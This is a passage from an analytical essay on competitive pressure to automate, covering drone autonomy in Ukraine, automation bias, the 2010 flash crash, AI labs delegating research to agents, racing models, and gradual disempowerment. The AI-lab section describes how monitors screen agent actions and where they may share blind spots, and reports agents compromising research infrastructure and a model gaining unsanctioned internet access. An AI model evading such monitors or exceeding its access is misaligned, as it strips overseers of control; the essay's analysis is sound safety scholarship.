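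The Pentagon also found it hard to replace one part of the system, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In the middle of a war, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not just "turn on a few other models", because fitting each one into classified networks takes a lot of work.

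### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Drone makers in Ukraine have a different reason to automate. The enemy keeps cutting the drone's connection to its pilot. The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's commands.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer on the target interferes most when the drone is close to it, which is also when control matters most. If the pilot is 10 km from the target and transmits with the same power as the jammer, the drone receives the two signals at equal strength halfway there. When the drone is 1 km from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's, and at 100 metres almost 10,000 times as strong. Hills and buildings make this worse by blocking the pilot's signal as the drone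 descends. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that between 60% and 80% of Ukrainian drones of this kind failed to reach their targets, with jamming among the main causes.

Each time one side has found a way around jamming, the other has responded. Pilots moved to new frequencies, and their opponents built jammers that covered more of them. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, and Ukrainian units followed. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and the pilot sees a clear picture until impact. But the spool is heavy, and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Both armies then hung nets over roads and looked for ways to shoot the drones down.

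The other solution is to let the drone finish the attack without its pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks its image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the radio fails. Other programs replace jammed satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven. Results will vary with the weather, the target and the drone, but an army short of pilots would find it hard to refuse even half that improvement.

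A drone that flies itself to a target its pilot has seen and chosen removes less human judgement than Lavender reportedly did. But if the enemy has jammed the link, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk into view. Flying 10 km would take six minutes. The human decision becomes less reliable as designers extend the distance a drone can fly alone, even though under the rules a person still counts as having chosen the target.

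In 2025 most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots, and when software took over, it usually handled navigation or the final approach. Use of such software was growing. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. A month earlier, Ukrainian military intelligence had said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, though this was one side's description of an enemy weapon. The term "semi-autonomous" was still in use in March 2026, when *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab school strike had exposed a familiar danger of such warfare.

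Of these wars, Ukraine most clearly supports the idea that rivalry drives delegation. Each army automates partly because the other jams its drones, and a unit that alone switched off its guidance software would again lose most of them. Fibre-optic cable is important because it solved much of the same problem while keeping the pilot in full control. A secure second-strike force similarly makes a government less afraid to wait while leaving the decision to launch with people.

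### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews and the targeting staff at Central Command relied on computers more than they should have, but in war this tendency is difficult to separate from poor training, bad data and fear. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for over-reliance directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, and recorded when participants followed the advice.

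People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. People also relied more on an AI that the researchers described as highly tested. Thom Hawkins, in the Modern War Institute article, had expected inexperienced leaders to defer to machines more than experienced ones do. The experiment suggests complete beginners may be safer than people who have just finished a short course.

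That pattern fits the Patriot crews, who knew how to operate the system but had not learned when it was likely to be wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants were members of the public who had no commander pressing them and would not die if they hesitated. An experiment with trained officers under a time limit would be better evidence about war.

Having the machine explain its answers may not be an effective remedy. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. It cites studies in which detailed explanations overloaded users, who then fell back on accepting the machine's answer. Users can also reject an accurate system after seeing it make one mistake. The review contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from hospitals and offices. But a targeting officer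 with 20 seconds to decide would presumably have even less use for a long explanation than a doctor.

### When automation reduces error

People also misidentify targets when computers play little part. In March 2026 three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, more aircraft than Patriot mistakenly destroyed in 2003. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. All six American aviators survived. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in December. Investigators had not yet fully explained either error, so software may have contributed.

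A clearer example comes from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, reported that it was descending towards them. They would have done better to believe the computer's data, unlike the people involved in the Patriot incidents of 2003, who should have doubted it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the *Vincennes* case alongside the Patriot incidents.

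Hawley does not oppose automation, despite the Army's record with Patriot. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on approving each interception may be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through. Distrusting the machine would then lead to deaths too. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases so that they learn when the system is reliable and when it needs a closer look. A crew could then leave it in automatic mode during a missile barrage and take over when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

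Computers could also help identify targets on the ground accurately. The information that might have saved the school in Minab had been in an American government system since 2019. A program that compared that system with the main target database could have found the discrepancy and sent it to an analyst, who would have had years before the war to look at the photographs.

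## Automated trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

Trading firms have given software more freedom than armies have. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged most trades in shares, currencies and other assets. Most of these markets are now almost entirely electronic. According to the CFTC, the American futures regulator, people set a trading program's price and quantity targets in advance, and the program then often runs without human intervention. Investors have mostly gained, because trading costs have fallen. But on 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in just over half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash.

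### Why a firm cannot slow down alone

Many trading firms make money by offering to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when news from another market raises the share's value to £10.03. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while rivals who saw the same news send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, the firm has to sell at £10.00 and loses 3p a share.

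Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. Firms can profit from it without secret information. If six equally fast firms see the news at the same moment and one of them has an offer to cancel, one of the other five will trade on that offer before it is cancelled five times out of six, and if the firm cancelling is slightly slower than the rest, this will happen every time.

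Two firms competing for such profits can both end up worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the profits are worth £10 million a year and a faster connection costs £3 million a year. If neither firm buys the connection, each makes £5 million. If only one buys it, that firm makes £7 million and the other nothing. If both buy it, each makes £2 million. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both buy, and each makes £3 million a year less than if neither had. The race does not use up the profits, which *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes as looking like a "constant".

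Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identified the losers, using about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to buy or cancel. The messages covered 43 trading days in 2015.

Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had an average of 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Light travels at most 3 km in that time, which is why firms pay to put their computers next to the exchange's. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long. Six firms won 82% of the races.

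The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of them the winner's trade was losing money one second later. But races accounted for 22% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they cost investors about 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading at short notice by 17%. They put the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated that figure from nine weeks in one country, and their range runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They think ordinary savers need not worry about the cost, though large investors should.

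### From the sell order to the recovery

The CFTC and the SEC, which regulates the American stock market, investigated the crash together, and their staffs released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*). The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. News about European government debt had unsettled traders all day. The CFTC's chairman, Gensler (2010), said in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* that by 2:30 p.m. in New York the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to 45% of their level earlier in the day.

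At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. Gensler compared this to "auto-pilot", but noted that the company and its broker chose to use a program instead of traders, to enter the whole order at once, and to pick a program that ignored price.

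High-frequency traders, the firms with the fastest programs, bought some of the contracts but tried to resell them within seconds, often to each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program responded to volume, so it sold faster. If other traders exchange 9,100 contracts a minute, a 9% share means selling 900. If they pass the same contracts around until the count reaches 27,300 a minute, the program sells 2,700.

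By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the market had fallen another 6.4%. Among other investors who meant to hold their positions overnight, sellers had sold a net total of about 45,000 contracts and buyers had bought only about 50,000. That left about 30,000 contracts for traders who would buy only at much lower prices.

The worst of the fall came between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff report's figures for those 14 seconds. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The index fell a further 1.7%. Orders to buy dropped to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.

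At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic sales threatens to push the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it does each morning. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise. More than half of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when the pause began.

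Individual shares fared worse. The staff report found that many firms' programs had stopped trading because of the sudden fall, so that people could check what was happening. Each stop was a sensible precaution, but together they removed buyers just as many small investors' automatic sell orders reached the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

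### Who or what caused it

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the staff report that there was "no one culprit". Much of the debate since then has been about how much the large sale was to blame. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, said its markets had functioned properly. Its records show that about 1.6 million E-minis traded in the hour of the crash, so the entire order was less than 5% of the volume. But volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb when the same contracts keep changing hands.

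Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could hardly have pushed the price down directly. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that only half its orders waited for buyers, while the other half were to sell immediately at the best available price. If they are right, the program could have pushed the price down directly, though with only part of its sales.

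To examine the fast traders' part in the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and compared second-by-second changes in those holdings with changes in the price. The relationship did not change significantly for these accounts while the price was falling, but it did for slower traders of the same type.

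This is good evidence that the fastest programs neither malfunctioned nor panicked, but they may still have made the crash worse. Even on calm days they tended to sell just before the price fell, which is consistent with latency arbitrage. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to fill a gap of 30,000. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply. A program that normally works well can add to a crash by behaving as it always does. The study covers only completed trades in one futures market, so it cannot show which orders the fast traders withdrew.

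Almost five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London day trader, of spoofing, or placing orders to mislead other traders rather than to trade (FIA, 2015). They alleged that he used modified commercial software to create a "false impression" of supply and demand in the E-mini, and that this contributed to the crash. Programs that read the list of waiting orders have no direct way to tell a false order from a real one. O'Brien feared that an enemy would exploit the same weakness in an automated nuclear warning system.

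Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing (Morris, 2016). He was sentenced to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement, according to Dechert (2020), the law firm that defended him. The judge was lenient because Sarao had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), which says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. That caution is reasonable, because although the guilty plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, the authorities alleged that he did so over five years, and the market collapsed like this only once. Spoofing alone is therefore a weak explanation for the crash.

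### Remedies for the damage and for the race

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. The five-second pause was a circuit breaker that worked quickly but covered only the E-mini. A separate breaker for the whole stock market was set to trigger at a 10% fall, and it never did. Gensler asked whether the pause in the E-mini should have come earlier. An earlier trigger has a drawback, since traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins.

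Price bands block only trades too far from recent prices and let other trading continue, so they would have prevented many of the absurd share prices of that afternoon. In 2013 American regulators introduced bands for individual shares and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7%. These measures limit the damage from a crash, but they do not change the reward for being a few microseconds faster on an ordinary day.

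Frequent batch auctions would remove most of that reward. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, 2011) proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them all as simultaneous, and carry them out at a single price. In the earlier example, the firm offering shares at £10.00 would usually have time to cancel. If it did not, its rivals would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards £10.03. An advantage of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, one ten-thousandth of the interval.

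Batching might not have prevented the 2010 crash. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that batching would encourage traders to offer larger quantities, which should make small flash crashes less likely. But a program prepared to sell 75,000 contracts at any price could still have run out of buyers. Batching also would not return decisions to people, because they cannot follow an auction every tenth of a second.

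Adopting it is also difficult. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so if one exchange changed its rules, firms would still race each other elsewhere. Aquilina and colleagues add that the few firms that profit from speed have good reason to defend the present system.

### How far the comparison with war holds

Trading firms, like states that fear a surprise attack and companies competing to build AI, may be unable to slow down safely on their own. But trading firms can feel pressure to keep up without fearing or disliking each other, as long as each expects another to be faster. Traders in the E-mini cannot even see who is on the other side of a trade.

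The exchange could halt the fall because it could make every trader in its market wait five seconds at the same time, so nobody gave a rival an advantage by waiting. Rival states have no common authority that can stop both sides' weapons. Communication channels may help them agree to stop, but a government that stops first still has to worry that the other will not.

The exchange's safeguard also had only the power to stop trading, and a mistaken halt would have delayed traders by five seconds. Governments would find it much harder to accept a machine that could block their own missiles, because a mistaken halt during a real attack could prevent them from retaliating, and an enemy might try to cause such a halt.

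Mistakes are also easier to undo in a market than in a war, since no authority can cancel a missile strike. Cancelling the worst trades returned the money, though someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price fell just short of the limit for cancellation and bore the loss. Researchers can also study trading races, which happen once a minute, but they don't have thousands of wars from which to learn how an automated nuclear system behaves.

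The idea behind batch auctions may carry over to military rivalry better than the trading halt does. Batch auctions reduce the advantage of acting first, as missiles that can survive an attack do in Schelling's model. But a government can make its own missiles harder to destroy without its rival's permission, while only the exchange, not a trading firm, can change how orders are handled.

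## AI companies that hand their own research to AI

AI companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, now have their current AI systems write code, run experiments and help train the systems that will replace them. They would have reason to do this even without rivals, because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) can work around the clock and in large numbers. But each company also expects the others to use agents, and one that stopped would fall behind, as a trading firm would if it gave up its fast connection.

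### What the agents do

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. No part of the work was fully automated.

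Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings and compared a sample with ratings by staff. According to Globaia, Claude and the staff gave the same rating in 59% of cases and differed by more than one level in only 3%. Two members of staff rating the same task agreed just 35% of the time, so Claude seems to rate tasks no worse than a colleague would. But an error of one level can move a task from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads", so the 26% is quite uncertain. The trend is better evidence, because Claude's share rose every month, from 1% in March to 12% in May and 22% in July, and rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a change that large.

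OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents working unaided in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

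An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company obtained such figures. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so a 46% success rate does not mean that agents perform 46% of OpenAI's research. Agents also could not yet complete a long project alone. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds 46% of the time, all five succeed about 2% of the time.

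Neither measure shows how much faster the companies are improving their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI.

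Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping "other AI developers". Anthropic's own assessments are not an adequate substitute. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

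### What people still decide

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Its data partly support this. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the months before September.

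People may not keep the job of judging what research to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A person who expects to agree with Claude's next choice has less reason to think it through before approving it.

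The volume of work also limits supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and made more than a billion decisions over the month. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks about 1 in 47,000. People review the blocked actions within a week. A second monitor checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Other AI classifiers sort these, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

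Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. People at Anthropic still make the main decisions and can intervene, but AI does nearly all the sensing. If the monitors share a blind spot with the agents they watch, the 50 records that reach a person may not include the ones that matter. Checking every record by hand would remove this weakness, but Anthropic would lose most of the agents' speed, and its rivals might not check their own records this way.

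### A model of racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure to cut safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

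Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to its rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the stronger one leads by Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety effort s and the weaker team accepts defeat, the weaker team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To win, the weaker team must cut its own safety effort to just below s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff about s − Δ. Cutting safety to win is better when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The stronger team therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety effort that gives its rival no reason to overtake it. If its lead is at least e, it can choose full safety.

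If the enmity e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the winner's safety effort is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving e to 0.25 reduces that chance to 20%. Distrust is therefore dangerous in this model even though neither team wants a disaster and both know the exact risk.

Information has a less obvious effect. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

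| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 16% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little reason to cut safety, because the cut would certainly make its AI more dangerous but would change who wins only in a close race. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones cut safety to have a chance of winning.

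Learning about the rival as well can lower or raise the risk. When the range is narrow, few teams feel secure, and learning that a rival is far behind lets some of them be more careful. When the range is wide, a strong team would normally assume it was well ahead and take full precautions, but it takes fewer if it learns that its rival is close. At this level of enmity, information about rivals raises the average risk once the range is wider than about 1.7.

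The real competition between AI companies looks close. Globaia's chart of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI shows that the company with the best score has changed 12 times since March 2023, or about once every four months. In the model, small leads like these produce the least safety.

Unlike the model's teams, real companies release many systems, and a company in second place can still earn a great deal. Safety work can also make a product more useful, since customers want a model that follows instructions. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on safety as well as capability, in which case delegation might raise s instead of lowering it. But in one week of July, Anthropic devoted only 6% of its research computing to safety. Of the computing used by AI doing research, 12% went to safety. Both figures are somewhat low because Anthropic counted work that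 helped both safety and capability as capability work.

### Racing between states

The American government and AI companies often describe the competition as a race with China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country would face three dangers in a race to build AI far more capable than people.

One risk is defeat, since at most one side can win and it might not be the United States. Another is war. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed country merely for running data centres.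 But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The last danger is that both countries lose control of AI. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. Developers who try to be careful can also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%.

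Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should compete hard because a "healthy lead" would let it "cash in" part of it for extra safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The two-team model supports part of this argument, since a larger lead allows more safety at any given level of enmity. A country that slowed down alone might also hand the decision to a less careful rival.

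But the model takes the lead as given, and a country that tries to extend its lead may cause its rival to speed up, which leaves the lead unchanged and increases enmity. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China neither attacks before the United States succeeds nor refuses its terms afterwards. The American government must also use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They think Aschenbrenner was reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, but point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

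A lead helps a government only if it knows when to stop and is willing to do so. A government that has spent years treating delay as defeat may struggle with both.

### Is there a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful whether or not anyone was racing. Such talk encourages governments to treat AI as a contest with one winner, makes cooperation look naive, and gives each side a reason to prepare in case the other is racing. In a later book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

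Some of the evidence supports this view. Rendall and colleagues find that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also say that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The American government has not always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if fear of China leads to lighter regulation. The Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI.

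China's public behaviour is limited evidence of its private plans, since a government could try to catch up without announcing it. Believing there is a race can also start one, because if American leaders act on that belief, Chinese leaders will have grounds for a fear they may not have had before. The rivalry between American companies is much easier to observe, and it would continue even if China were not trying to build superintelligence.

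### Whether competitors can slow down

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to go public, which gave it a strong commercial reason to keep improving its products. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but most of the acceleration came before Amodei's request, so the finding doesn't show that the company ignored it.

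OpenAI's record is a better test, because the company stopped some of its work several times that year. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training. It brought the service back with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

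On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved the work to more secure systems. In the following week it cut the computing power for models of Astra's class by 59.2% but raised it by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the cut. On these figures, Astra's class had used about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of pace must cover how the computing power freed by a restriction is used.

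*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. When the work resumed, the company cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

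These pauses show that people at OpenAI can still stop their systems, and that the company will accept a delay when it finds a fault in its own safeguards. But the September pause lasted eleven days, too short for a competitor to gain much. A year-long pause to solve a harder problem could let competitors gain much more, and no leading company has tried one.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a series of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

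Such limits need a measure of ability. Pachocki suggested one based partly on perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using this one for a limit:

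- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.
- Companies could easily game it.
- It would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

The third drawback resembles what happened at OpenAI in August, when restricting one AI model shifted computing power to others. A limit that covered several measures would be harder to get around, but also harder to agree on. Publishing results also has a drawback. In the model, learning that a rival is close can make a team cut safety, and companies that share their results each month will know exactly how close they are. But without shared figures, they could not set a common limit or notice when somebody had crossed it.

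Even a good measure would not remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose the two teams in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, both promise a safety effort of 0.8. The weaker team can expect a payoff of 0.4 if it keeps its promise. If it secretly cuts its effort to just under 0.6, it wins and can expect almost 0.6. With an enmity of 0.25, keeping the promise is worth 0.6, so cheating gains nothing. Rivals who distrust each other less can therefore rely on promises that more distrustful rivals would have to verify. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify.

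The companies' statements differ on how much a slowdown depends on others. In its September report, OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on any system it cannot adequately safeguard, with no exception for what competitors do. Pachocki's proposal would also let each company adopt the limits individually. Anthropic emphasizes joint action more. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's view that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, in a way that others can verify, and the company expects its own figures to change if the industry coordinates.

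Earlier safety policies said more directly what would happen if a rival did not adopt similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small. Either clause could be reasonable for one company, but if every company had one, a single careless developer could give all the others grounds to lower their safeguards.

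## Theories of gradual loss of human control

When a company lets AI do more of its research, someone there makes that decision and could in principle reverse it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if companies, governments and households all made such decisions for years. People could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even without a sudden takeover.

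Suppose a city replaces the clerks who assess benefit claims with software. After a year, it could rehire them. Ten years later, the clerks have other careers, claimants use their own AI to file ten times as many claims, and the courts accept appeals only in a format that the city's software produces. The city could still go back to clerks, but it would need ten times as many as before, and the courts would have to accept appeals in other formats.

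A loss of human control is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Influence here means the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules that govern AI. A society could meet this test even if officials kept formal control, but more automation is not enough on its own.

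### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People steer institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them, a government that impoverishes its people loses tax revenue, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd cannot be sure they will obey. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

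Some historical evidence supports this premise. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people's work and tend to respond less to their citizens. David Duvenaud, a co-author, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can keep serving its people even when it no longer needs their taxes.

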